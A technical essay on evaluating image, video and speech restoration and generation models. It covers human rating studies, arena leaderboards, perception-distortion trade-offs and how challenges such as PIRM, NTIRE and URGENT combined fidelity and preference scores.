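Online participants may click at random, use a poor screen or misunderstand the task. Researchers can reduce these problems by screening participants beforehand, as in HYPE's qualifying test, and by including questions with known answers in the study. Sach and colleagues' speech tests included clips of obviously good or bad quality, and clips in which a voice interrupted to tell the listener which answer to select.

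The RAESR study had three catch trials per participant, each comparing a RAESR output with a plain enlargement of the input. The researchers excluded anyone who failed more than one, and anyone whose median answer took less than three seconds. They fixed both rules before collecting the votes, which stopped them from choosing the rules that gave the best result. But someone who picks left or right at random has a 50% chance of passing the catch trials by getting at least two of the three right. With ten trials and a pass mark of eight, the chance would be about 5%.

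Catch trials can also exclude honest people. Participants in the study were asked to consider whether anything was invented or changed. A plain enlargement is blurred but contains nothing invented, so a participant who took fidelity very seriously could have preferred it.

Training and control questions, which have known answers, should use pictures that people agree on. Kukuzei and colleagues had nine experts rate 20 pictures, dropped the five with the most disagreement and made their training and control questions from the other 15. The main test should keep contested pictures, because they often show where two models differ.

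Careful presentation can control some sources of error without screening. The RAESR study randomised which restoration appeared on the left, shuffled the order of the trials and never showed a participant the same scene twice. When participants compare videos with sound, they might prefer a clip just because it is louder. *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, describes adjusting all clips to the same loudness before anyone hears them.

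### How many ratings are enough

Kukuzei and colleagues chose the number of ratings per picture by comparing averages from smaller numbers of ratings with averages from at least 20. With 13 ratings, the rank correlation was 0.983 (95% confidence interval 0.970 to 0.990), and they adopted 13 as the minimum. The correlation was also 0.983 with 10 ratings but 0.974 with 12, so the differences in this range are probably noise.

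These correlations are less reassuring than they look. With 19 ratings the correlation was 0.999, which suggests that the smaller groups of ratings were part of the 20 they were compared with. An average always resembles a larger average that contains it. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance in true quality between pictures and $\sigma^2$ the variance between ratings of the same picture. The expected correlation between the average of $m$ ratings and the average of $n$ ratings that include them is

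$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/m}}$$

If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 1 on the five-point scale, the mean of 13 ratings has a correlation of 0.987 with the mean of the 20 ratings that include them. Its correlation with the mean of 20 ratings from new people would be about 0.94.

The answer also depends on how much the pictures differ in quality. The pilot included a wide range. If a set contained only good outputs, with a $\tau$ of 0.3, the correlation with 20 new ratings would fall to about 0.59. Even a metric that measured each picture's true quality perfectly would then correlate with the 13-rating averages at only 0.73. Noise in the ratings may therefore explain part of the low correlations for diffusion outputs in DISRQAD, if those outputs span a narrow range of quality, but it can hardly explain why so many metrics fell below 0.3.

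If individual ratings of a picture have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval around the average of 13 ratings is about ±0.54 points. That is too wide to separate two pictures of similar quality, but the error shrinks when researchers average a model's ratings over hundreds of pictures.

More ratings don't help if they come from the same few people or concern the same few pictures. DISRQAD has more than 205,000 ratings from a group of just over 80 people, which is roughly 2,500 each. If those people happen to like strong sharpening, collecting another 100,000 ratings from them won't reveal it. For the average of $n$ answers from $R$ raters about $I$ pictures, the squared standard error is roughly

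$$\mathrm{SE}^2\approx\frac{\sigma_I^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance between pictures, $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between raters, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the remaining variance. Only the last term shrinks when the same people answer more questions about the same pictures.

The 84.2% preference result came from 600 answers, but 20 people gave them about only 40 pictures, so the answers weren't independent. If they had been, the 95% interval would be about 3 percentage points either way. If the true win rate had a standard deviation of 20 points between pictures and 10 between people, the interval would be about 8 points either way, and the result would still be far above 50%. A program can calculate a similar interval by repeatedly resampling the pictures and raters with replacement and recalculating the win rate each time.

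Narrow wins are less reliable. The paper on RAESR concludes that people preferred the model to every rival, including a weak win over TSD-SR. If the votes are treated as independent, the 95% interval for RAESR's share is about 46% to 60% against TSD-SR and 51% to 65% against SUPIR. The first interval includes 50%, so the votes don't show that people prefer RAESR to TSD-SR. The second could also include 50% once it allowed for differences between pictures and between people.

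### Which pictures take part

In the comparison of SUPIR and HAT that Yu and colleagues describe, people judged SUPIR at least as good as HAT in 83.5% of cases overall. But they judged HAT at least as good as SUPIR in 77.7% of cases for hand-drawn pictures and 66.6% for cartoons and comics.

"At least as good" includes ties, so these figures are not win rates. For the cartoons, people must have judged SUPIR strictly better in the remaining 33.4% of answers. HAT won more often than SUPIR only if fewer than 33.2% of answers were ties, and Yu and colleagues don't report the number of ties. The reversal for hand-drawn pictures is more certain because it would hold unless ties exceeded 55.4%, and SUPIR's overall lead would hold unless they exceeded 67%. Publishing wins, losses and ties separately, as the paper on RAESR does, avoids this uncertainty.

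Yu and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for different kinds of scene. Someone restoring old comics or wedding photographs can then look up the result that applies to them.

### Public image and video arenas

An arena, a website for blind comparisons, continuously collects votes on outputs, usually generated from prompts that visitors write. Developers have built arenas for images, video, synthetic speech and other kinds of output. Arenas collect far more votes than a laboratory study and test every model with the same procedure. On January 19, 2026, the text-to-image leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 4,269,684 votes on 42 models.

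One Google model had 717,212 votes and a score interval of ±3 points, while the top model, from OpenAI, had 45,800 votes and an interval of ±4. Nearly 16 times as many votes barely narrowed the interval, probably because each model's score is relative to its opponents' scores, which are also uncertain. The intervals cover only chance variation in the votes, so they don't show whether the voters or their prompts represent anyone else.

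Prompts from Arena's visitors reflect real use, but they favour some kinds of image over others. Arena analysed more than 4 million prompts and found that about 43% asked for photorealistic or cinematic pictures and about 10% for 3D imagery. It responded by publishing separate rankings for seven categories. In late January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but sixth for portraits, and GPT-Image-1.5 led overall but ranked below Nano Banana Pro for 3D imagery.

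Some Arena prompts don't ask for a picture, such as a request for a plain-text résumé and a joke about currency trading. Arena used a language model to remove about 15% of prompts, after which strong models gained points and weak ones lost them. We would expect this if the removed votes were close to random. If one model wins 70% of the serious votes but 15% of all votes are coin tosses, its overall win rate is 67%, which shrinks its lead from 147 points to 123. But a wider spread of scores doesn't by itself prove that a ranking has become more accurate, because removing any group of prompts that favours weak models would have the same effect.

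Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a more controlled arena. As of late 2026, the company counts only votes from private evaluators it has screened. Its staff curate the prompts and sample them evenly across ten uses, such as advertising and interface design, and nine abilities, such as lettering and anatomy. Each pair of images appears beside short hints about what to look for. The hints make the votes more informative about difficult prompts, but they also change the question evaluators are answering. After reading a hint about lettering, an evaluator may choose a picture they would not have picked for its overall look.

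Artificial Analysis' own scores show how much such changes can matter. An earlier version of its *Text to Image Leaderboard*, from around the middle of 2026, used votes from the public. The table compares the scores of that version's top five models with their scores in a later version from that autumn.

| Model | Mid-2026, public votes | Autumn 2026, screened evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 1339 | 1171 |
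| GPT Image 1.5 | 1265 | 1105 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 | 1265 | 1020 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1255 | 1124 |
| Cosmos3-Super (agentic) | 1230 | 993 |

The general drop in scores means nothing because the level of the scale is arbitrary, but the gaps between models are informative. GPT Image 2 led GPT Image 1.5 by 74 points on the old list and 66 on the new one, so the gap between them hardly changed. HiDream was tied with GPT Image 1.5 on the old list but trailed it by 85 points on the new one, which corresponds to losing 62% of comparisons between the two.

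The voters are only one possible reason. The prompts may also have changed. HiDream and Cosmos3-Super had both joined the old list within the previous month, so their scores were probably based on fewer votes. The company would have to show both groups the same pairs of pictures to isolate the effect of the voters.

The gap between two models also varies from one arena to another. In August 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a gain of 79 points over MAI-Image-2.5, equivalent to winning 61% of direct contests. On Artificial Analysis' autumn list, the gain was 45 points, or 56%. According to Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026), GPT Image 2 led Arena by more than 240 points in April, equivalent to winning about 80% of contests with the runner-up. Its lead on Artificial Analysis in mid-2026 was 74 points, or about 60%. GPT Image 2 ranked first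 on both sites at the time, and MAI-Image-2.6 ranked above its predecessor on both, so the choice of site affects the size of a lead much more than which model is ahead.

Artificial Analysis replaces some of its image prompts every month, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to them. It considers retiring a prompt if the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. Retiring these prompts saves votes but tends to widen the gaps between models' ratings. If the leading model wins 70% of votes on four fifths of the prompts and 50% on the rest, its overall rate is 66% and its lead is 115 rating points. Removing the evenly split prompts raises the lead to 147 points without any change in the models. Users whose prompts resemble the retired ones would then see a difference on the leaderboard that they wouldn't notice in practice.

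*K-Sort Arena* (2025) saves votes in another way, by choosing which models to compare according to how much each comparison should improve the ranking. In its analysis, the total loss from poor choices grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, rather than in proportion to it as under random pairing, so the ranking can settle sooner.

Artificial Analysis no longer counts votes from the public in its video arena. In the text-to-video test with sound, about one in five comparisons is a quality check with a strong consensus answer, and the company discards every vote from a session that fails these checks. Evaluators can vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds. In the tests with sound, the company also asks them to wear headphones and judge the audio.

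A vote on video with sound combines even more qualities than a vote on a picture. A clip could win for its dialogue despite clumsy movement. The company also runs a silent test, but with different prompts, so a difference between the two rankings may come from the prompts as well as the sound. Asking evaluators to judge picture and sound separately on the same clips would isolate the effect of the sound.

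The company acknowledges that its intervals may be slightly too narrow because they treat every vote as independent, when votes by the same evaluator or on the same prompt may be related. This matters most near the top of the image list, where GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst has 1195 points and GPT Image 2.5 Flare has 1189, each with an interval of 9 points either way. A 6-point lead means winning 50.9% of contests, so the leaderboard sensibly ranks both models as possibly first or second.

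Scores for images and videos generated from text measure preference and how well an output follows its prompt. They are poor evidence for choosing a model to restore a photograph or a recording, because a restoration also has to be faithful to what was photographed or recorded.

### When people want different things

Collecting more votes narrows the interval around a score but doesn't necessarily reduce the disagreement between raters. In the LPIPS study, one rater agreed with another on only 73.4% of super-resolution pairs. If every pair had divided raters in the same proportion, the split would have been about 84 to 16. Real pairs vary, so some were close to unanimous and others nearly even.

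When people split evenly between two versions of an image, they may see no real difference and be choosing almost at random, or half may firmly prefer natural skin while the other half prefer it smoothed. A researcher can tell these apart by showing some pairs to the same person twice. People who guess will repeat their first choice about half the time, while people with firm tastes will nearly always repeat it.

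The Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish an audience divided by taste from one in which everyone slightly prefers the same model. If 60% of voters always choose vivid pictures and 40% always choose restrained ones, the vivid model leads by about 70 points on the Elo scale. It would have the same lead if every voter chose it 60% of the time. In the first case, 40% of the audience would be better off with the model that came second. Removing prompts with even results makes such splits harder to find, because a prompt that divides people by taste looks the same as one on which the models are equally good.

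An earlier page, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Model Leaderboard*, offered visitors a personal ranking after 30 votes. Even if all 30 votes compared the same two models, the 95% interval around an even result would be plus or minus 18 percentage points, so someone who preferred one model 60% of the time could easily appear to prefer the other. With the votes spread over dozens of models, the ranking can show little more than a strong dislike. Someone with a particular job in mind would learn more by running two or three models on their own material, with the names hidden, and repeating some of the comparisons on another day.

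## Combining fidelity and preference in one evaluation

Whether a sharper look is worth the risk of a wrong detail depends on what the picture is for. People trying two or three models on their own photographs can decide this for each picture, but researchers comparing dozens of models for other people don't know how the pictures will be used. Some researchers therefore report fidelity and perceptual quality separately. Competition organisers have to pick a winner, so they need a fixed rule for combining the two.

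### The perception-distortion plane

Blau and Michaeli suggest plotting each model with distortion on one axis and perceptual quality on the other. One model dominates another if it has both less distortion and better perceptual quality. A model is admissible within a group if no other member dominates it.

The table shows four invented systems. The error is the root mean squared error (RMSE), and lower is better in both columns.

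| System | Error | Perceptual index |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5.0 |
| B | 12 | 3.0 |
| C | 13 | 3.5 |
| D | 15 | 2.0 |

B dominates C. A, B and D are all admissible, since A has the lowest error, D looks best, and B looks better than A and has lower error than D. The two measures alone can't determine which of the three is best. Low error and realism conflict near the theoretical limit, so comparisons of good models will often have no single winner.

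Admissibility also depends on which systems and measures are included. C would be admissible if B were left out, or if the researchers added a third measure, such as the number of misread letters on signs, and C did best on it. Adding measures can only make it harder for one system to dominate another, so a comparison with ten measures may rule out almost no systems.

Blau and Michaeli recommend measuring distortion with a full-reference metric and perceptual quality with a no-reference metric. They recommend this as a fast substitute for human ratings only if the no-reference metric correlates well with those ratings. Where it doesn't, as with the removal of heavy blur, they recommend human ratings or a network trained to tell outputs from real images. Standard metrics agree poorly with ratings of diffusion outputs, so people should probably rate perceptual quality for current models.

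Human raters can judge both fidelity and preference. In *Enhancing Blind Face Restoration through Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 12 participants saw pairs of restored faces beside the original. They chose the more realistic face and, separately, the one closer to the original person's identity. The new model beat DiffBIR on both questions, and this comparison used no automated metrics.

### Error bands in the 2018 PIRM challenge

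The first competition to use the plane was a 2018 super-resolution challenge at PIRM, a workshop on perceptual image restoration. Blau, Mechrez and colleagues (2018), in *2018 PIRM Challenge on Perceptual Image Super-resolution*, describe how 21 teams enlarged 100 test images fourfold. The organisers set three limits on the error and, under each limit, ranked entries by a perceptual index:

$$\mathrm{PI}=\tfrac12\big((10-\mathrm{Ma})+\mathrm{NIQE}\big)$$

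The 2018 PIRM challenge on perceptual image super-resolution set three limits on pixel error, measured as RMSE, and ranked the entries under each limit by a perceptual index. The index is the average of NIQE and 10 minus Ma, a no-reference metric designed for super-resolution, where higher is better. An output with a Ma score of 8 and a NIQE of 3 has an index of 2.5, and a lower index is better. Each error limit produced a different winner.

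| Limit on error | Winner | Perceptual index | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | IPCV | 2.709 | 11.48 |
| 12.5 | TTI | 2.199 | 12.40 |
| 16 | SuperSR | 1.978 | 15.30 |

The limits correspond to a PSNR of about 26.9, 26.2 and 24.0 decibels. If the loosest limit had been 14.5 instead of 16, it would have excluded SuperSR's entry, and BOE would have won with an index of 2.019. A limit of 13.5 would have excluded BOE too, and TTI would have won with 2.040. This assumes that the teams would have submitted the same entries, which is doubtful because they clearly aimed at the limits. Under the strictest limit, seven of the nine best entries had an error within 0.06 of the maximum.

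The organisers treated index differences of up to 0.01 as too small to count and, in those cases, ranked the entry with the lower error first. BOE therefore took second place under the loosest limit, although two other teams had an index of 2.013.

To check the index, Blau and colleagues had 35 people rate how real the outputs looked without seeing the originals. Across ten of the top entries, the rank correlation between the index and the ratings was 0.83, but they note that the agreement was weaker among entries in the same band. The ratings therefore confirm that allowing more error produced more realistic pictures, but they give much less support to the choice of winner within each band.

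### Adding the scores together

A weighted sum is simpler than bands. It adds each invented system's error to $k$ times its perceptual index, and the system with the lowest total wins, so the choice of $k$ determines the winner.

| System | $k=0.5$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **12.5** | 20 | 30 |
| B | 13.5 | **18** | 24 |
| C | 14.75 | 20 | 27 |
| D | 16 | 19 | **23** |

C can't win with any positive weight because B dominates it. But a weighted sum can also exclude an admissible system. If B's index were 4.2 instead of 3.0, no other system would dominate it, yet either A or D would have a lower total at every value of $k$. An error limit of 12.5 would still select B, so bands can select a compromise that no weighted sum would.

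The super-resolution challenge at NTIRE 2026, a workshop on image restoration, used one ranking for each goal. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026*, report that 31 teams competed. One track ranked them by PSNR alone and the other by a sum of six metrics:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Score}={}&(1-\mathrm{LPIPS})+(1-\mathrm{DISTS})+\text{CLIP-IQA}\\&+\mathrm{MANIQA}+\frac{\mathrm{MUSIQ}}{100}+\max\Big(0,\frac{10-\mathrm{NIQE}}{10}\Big)\end{aligned}$$

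The terms have unequal influence on the score, even though they look equally weighted. Across the 31 teams, CLIP-IQA ranged from 0.39 to 0.97, while DISTS ranged from 0.06 to 0.19. CLIP-IQA's range was about 4.5 times as wide, so it created much larger differences between the teams' scores.

The two leading teams were close enough for the choice of terms to decide the result.

| Team | LPIPS and DISTS terms | Four no-reference terms | Total |
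|---|---|---|---|
| SamsungAICamera | 1.786 | 2.999 | 4.785 |
| VEPG | 1.744 | 3.022 | 4.767 |

Without the two full-reference terms, VEPG would have won. In the PSNR track it came 25th, with 25.61 decibels against Samsung's 33.73.

Samsung's team won both tracks, but this is weak evidence that people would like its pictures most, because the ranking included no human votes and the team trained its model on all six metrics in the perceptual score. VEPG trained on five of them. The third-placed team, HONORAICamera, added a training loss to raise its CLIP-IQA score and reported that the loss could create false textures. The team said its pictures were more natural without the loss, so it had a reason to submit the less natural version.

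### A minimum standard of fidelity

*The Second Challenge on Real-World Face Restoration at NTIRE 2026* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another competition that required a minimum level of fidelity and then ranked teams only by appearance. Teams restored 450 damaged photographs of faces. A face recognition network, AdaFace, measured how similar each restored face was to the damaged input, and a team could have at most 10 faces below the required similarity. Teams within this limit were ranked by a sum of five no-reference metrics and FID.

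This rule excluded Team BVI, whose score of 4.09 would have put it fifth of ten, because 82 of its faces failed the identity test. The choice of limit matters here too, because the winner, MiPlusCV, had one failure. If the organisers had allowed none, only two teams would have remained, and HONORAICamera would have moved from third place to first.

A limit of zero would probably be too strict, because the identity test is uncertain. The photographs were real damaged ones with no clean originals, so AdaFace compared each restoration with a blurred or faded face. The organisers set the required similarity at 0.6 for some sources and 0.3 for the worst ones. A restored face can also pass with the wrong eye colour or an invented scar, as long as AdaFace still recognises the person.

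The minimum standard doesn't stop teams from optimizing directly for the appearance score either. The rules allowed teams to use no-reference metrics in training and testing. MiPlusCV trained on three of the metrics in the score, and the fourth-placed team, YuFans, adjusted the pixels of each finished picture to raise its CLIP-IQA score.

### Averaging ranks in the URGENT challenges

Metrics can only be added meaningfully if their scales are comparable. The 2025 URGENT speech enhancement challenge avoided this problem by using ranks. Saijo and colleagues ranked the entries on each of 14 measures, averaged each entry's ranks within each of five categories, and then averaged the five results. The table shows the calculation for system 1, which won overall, system 3, which came third, and system 13, which listeners rated highest in English even though its output contained speech that was not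 in the original.

| Category | System 1 | System 3 | System 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-reference metrics | 6.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Comparison with the clean sound | 1.5 | 7.0 | 21.7 |
| Phone similarity and speech features | 1.0 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| Speaker similarity and character accuracy | 1.0 | 5.5 | 21.5 |
| Listeners' ratings (English) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **Average** | **2.97** | **4.47** | **12.53** |

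With equal weights for the five categories, the listeners count for a fifth of the total. If they counted for half and the other categories shared the rest equally, system 3 would win with 3.54, ahead of system 1 with 3.73. System 13 would still be far behind, at 8.21. System 13 would win only if the listeners and the no-reference metrics together had about 90% of the weight. The ranking therefore protects well against invented speech, but which of the more faithful systems comes first depends on the weights.

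Averaging ranks discards the size of each difference, and it can let a weak entry change the winner. Suppose X sounds better than Y, but Y gets more words right. Each has one first and one second place, so they tie with an average rank of 1.5. If a third system, Z, sounds worse than both but falls between them on words, X drops to third on words. Its average becomes 2.0 and Y wins, although neither X nor Y has changed.

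*ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the challenge used averaged ranks on objective metrics to shortlist six of 23 entries, then used listening tests to determine their order. A shortlist of this kind would have excluded system 13 from the 2025 challenge. Listeners rated system 3 highest of the six systems that would have been shortlisted, so it would have won instead of system 1.

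Shortlisting greatly reduces the number of answers the listening test needs. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (2026), which reused the data, describes 840 recordings processed by each of the six shortlisted systems. Listeners rated every output and compared all 15 pairs of systems, typically giving eight answers per output and per pair, for a total of about 141,000. Comparing all 23 entries in pairs would have taken about 1.7 million answers.

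The shortlist still depends on metrics that a team can manipulate. In *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) took outputs from seven URGENT 2026 systems and added a small signal to each. A program adjusted the signal step by step to raise the average of the challenge's four no-reference metrics while keeping the sound close to the original.

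On the public leaderboard, this lifted the organisers' baseline system from 13th place to sixth, which would have been enough to reach the listening test. Raising DNSMOS alone didn't help, because the other three metrics fell. When all four were raised together, Distill-MOS, a fifth predictor that the program had not used, changed by at most 0.03 for any system.

Eleven listeners then compared original and altered outputs from two of the finalists on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the altered versions 0.2 to 1.2 points lower, which is no clear difference. The test used only ten recordings, but it still detected a gap of 8.5 points between the two finalists. Ochiai and colleagues recommend that organisers keep the predictors secret and leave the final decision to listeners.

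The test by Ochiai and colleagues also gives a reason for caution about listening tests. Their listeners preferred RICK2000 to the other finalist, baird, but in the challenge's own listening test RICK2000 had come last and baird first. The two tests used different recordings and rating methods, and they draw no conclusion about which system is better.

### What papers report and what critics propose

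Most papers on image restoration have no such rules. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, 25 of the 26 models came with PSNR results, 22 with SSIM results and only five with a user study. For newer metrics, they counted only models published after the metric existed. Of those models, 50% had LPIPS results and 75% had CLIP-IQA results. User studies have become more common since about 2024.

Real-ESRGAN was the only model without PSNR results, and it had the most GitHub stars, at 34,100. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that practical success doesn't depend on benchmark scores. But this is only one example, and people also star software because it is free and easy to run. The 26 models are a selection of well-known work, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

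Yu and colleagues ask for changes from several groups:

- Reviewers should not reject a generative method over a small drop in PSNR if it clearly improves realism and keeps the content plausible.
- Benchmark organisers should replace single-score leaderboards with separate results for each type of scene and damage.
- Researchers should avoid tricks such as oversharpening, report what a method gives up, and use human-aligned measures or vision-language models as their main evidence.
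- The field as a whole should build a public arena for restored images, with blind comparisons and Elo ratings.

Their own comparison of SUPIR and HAT supports the request to organisers, since people preferred SUPIR overall but HAT on hand-drawn pictures. The advice to rely on vision-language models is harder to defend, because Song and colleagues found that two recent ones agreed with people less often than MUSIQ did on super-resolution outputs.

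Yu and colleagues also set out the case for keeping metrics central to evaluation. Metrics are cheap and reproducible, so researchers can use them to compare work across laboratories and years, while preferences vary between people and cultures, and even in one person over time. In medical imaging and remote sensing, agreement with the physical measurement often matters more than how an image looks.

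Some critics of reference metrics accept the arguments for them but reply that they are now also used for purposes they don't suit. These critics would keep metrics for training, quick experiments and large comparisons, have people judge work meant for human viewers, and set separate criteria for safety-critical fields.

This reply deals well with the safety-critical uses but only partly with the noise in human preferences. The better studies measure that noise and report it as an interval, but a small study still cannot distinguish similar models. The argument from reproducibility is also weaker than it sounds, because the altered speech recordings would get the same high scores every time someone recomputed them, and the listeners would still hear no improvement.

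### How much fidelity each use needs

Yu and colleagues divide applications into safety-critical ones and entertainment. For entertainment, viewers' choices can decide most of the result, with a light check that faces still belong to the same people and legible text hasn't changed. *The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (2026) combined a perceptual score with speed on a phone chip. That suits snapshots, but looks and speed are weak evidence that the text on a photographed receipt is still correct.

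Archives fit neither group, because people look at restored photographs for pleasure but historians may also use them as evidence, so an invented badge or street name does lasting harm. Since a damaged photograph usually has no clean original to compare with, an archive could add artificial damage to scans of well-preserved pictures from the same period, restore them with each model, and count the altered faces and words. It could then let viewers choose among the models that stay below a fixed error rate. For photographs that were already damaged, the archive can check only that a restoration is consistent with the surviving image, so it should also keep the unrestored scan.

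In compression, the encoder has the original, so it can decode its own file, compare the two, and use more bits wherever a face or a word has changed. The evaluation must also account for bit rate. A system whose output looks better and has less distortion isn't strictly better if its files are larger, so a fair comparison holds file size constant. The required fidelity can also vary within one film, since viewers don't mind if the film grain changes but need the subtitles to be correct.

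Medical images need the strictest minimum for fidelity, and it should be based on what the diagnosis requires. A high average PSNR isn't enough, because common full-reference metrics did little better than chance at detecting many of the errors that researchers planted in brain scans. Remote sensing has the same problem. In *The First Challenge on Remote Sensing Infrared Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (2026), PSNR dominated the ranking, and the top five teams were within 0.15 decibels of each other, or about 3.5% in squared error. A difference that small is almost no help in identifying which model erased a small hot spot.

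Expert ratings don't solve this if the experts are asked about appearance. In *Efficient Vision Mamba for MRI Super-Resolution via Hybrid Selective Scanning* (2025), three certified medical physicists rated 25 brain and 25 prostate cases, giving the top score for sharp anatomical detail with minimal artefacts. An image could earn that score even if it showed a sharp blood vessel that the patient doesn't have. Ratings like these are useful for choosing among models that have already passed a test of whether readers find the right lesions in their images.

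### Which designs have been tested on people

None of the studies above tested whether these proposed minimum standards for different uses would help an archive or a hospital choose better models. In the competitions, human judgements supported PIRM's index across its bands and determined the final order in URGENT 2026, but they played no part in ranking the NTIRE super-resolution and face restoration entries.

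Two other NTIRE 2026 competitions did use human scores. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Single Image Reflection Removal in the Wild* (2026) reports objective metrics for all 11 teams but ranks them only by human scores. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Short-form UGC Video Restoration in the Wild* (2026) has one ranking from a user study and another from objective measures. The same team came first in both rankings, but the rules allowed different outputs for each, so this doesn't prove that one version of a video was both the most faithful and the best liked.

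The raters in these competitions were judging test material, not choosing a tool for their own pictures or recordings. Arenas come closer to that kind of choice. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes several for text-to-image generation and image editing, including one from Alibaba that requires at least 10,000 comparisons per model before it publishes a result. Yu and colleagues' restoration arena is still a proposal, and it would also have to show voters the damaged input and, where one exists, the original.
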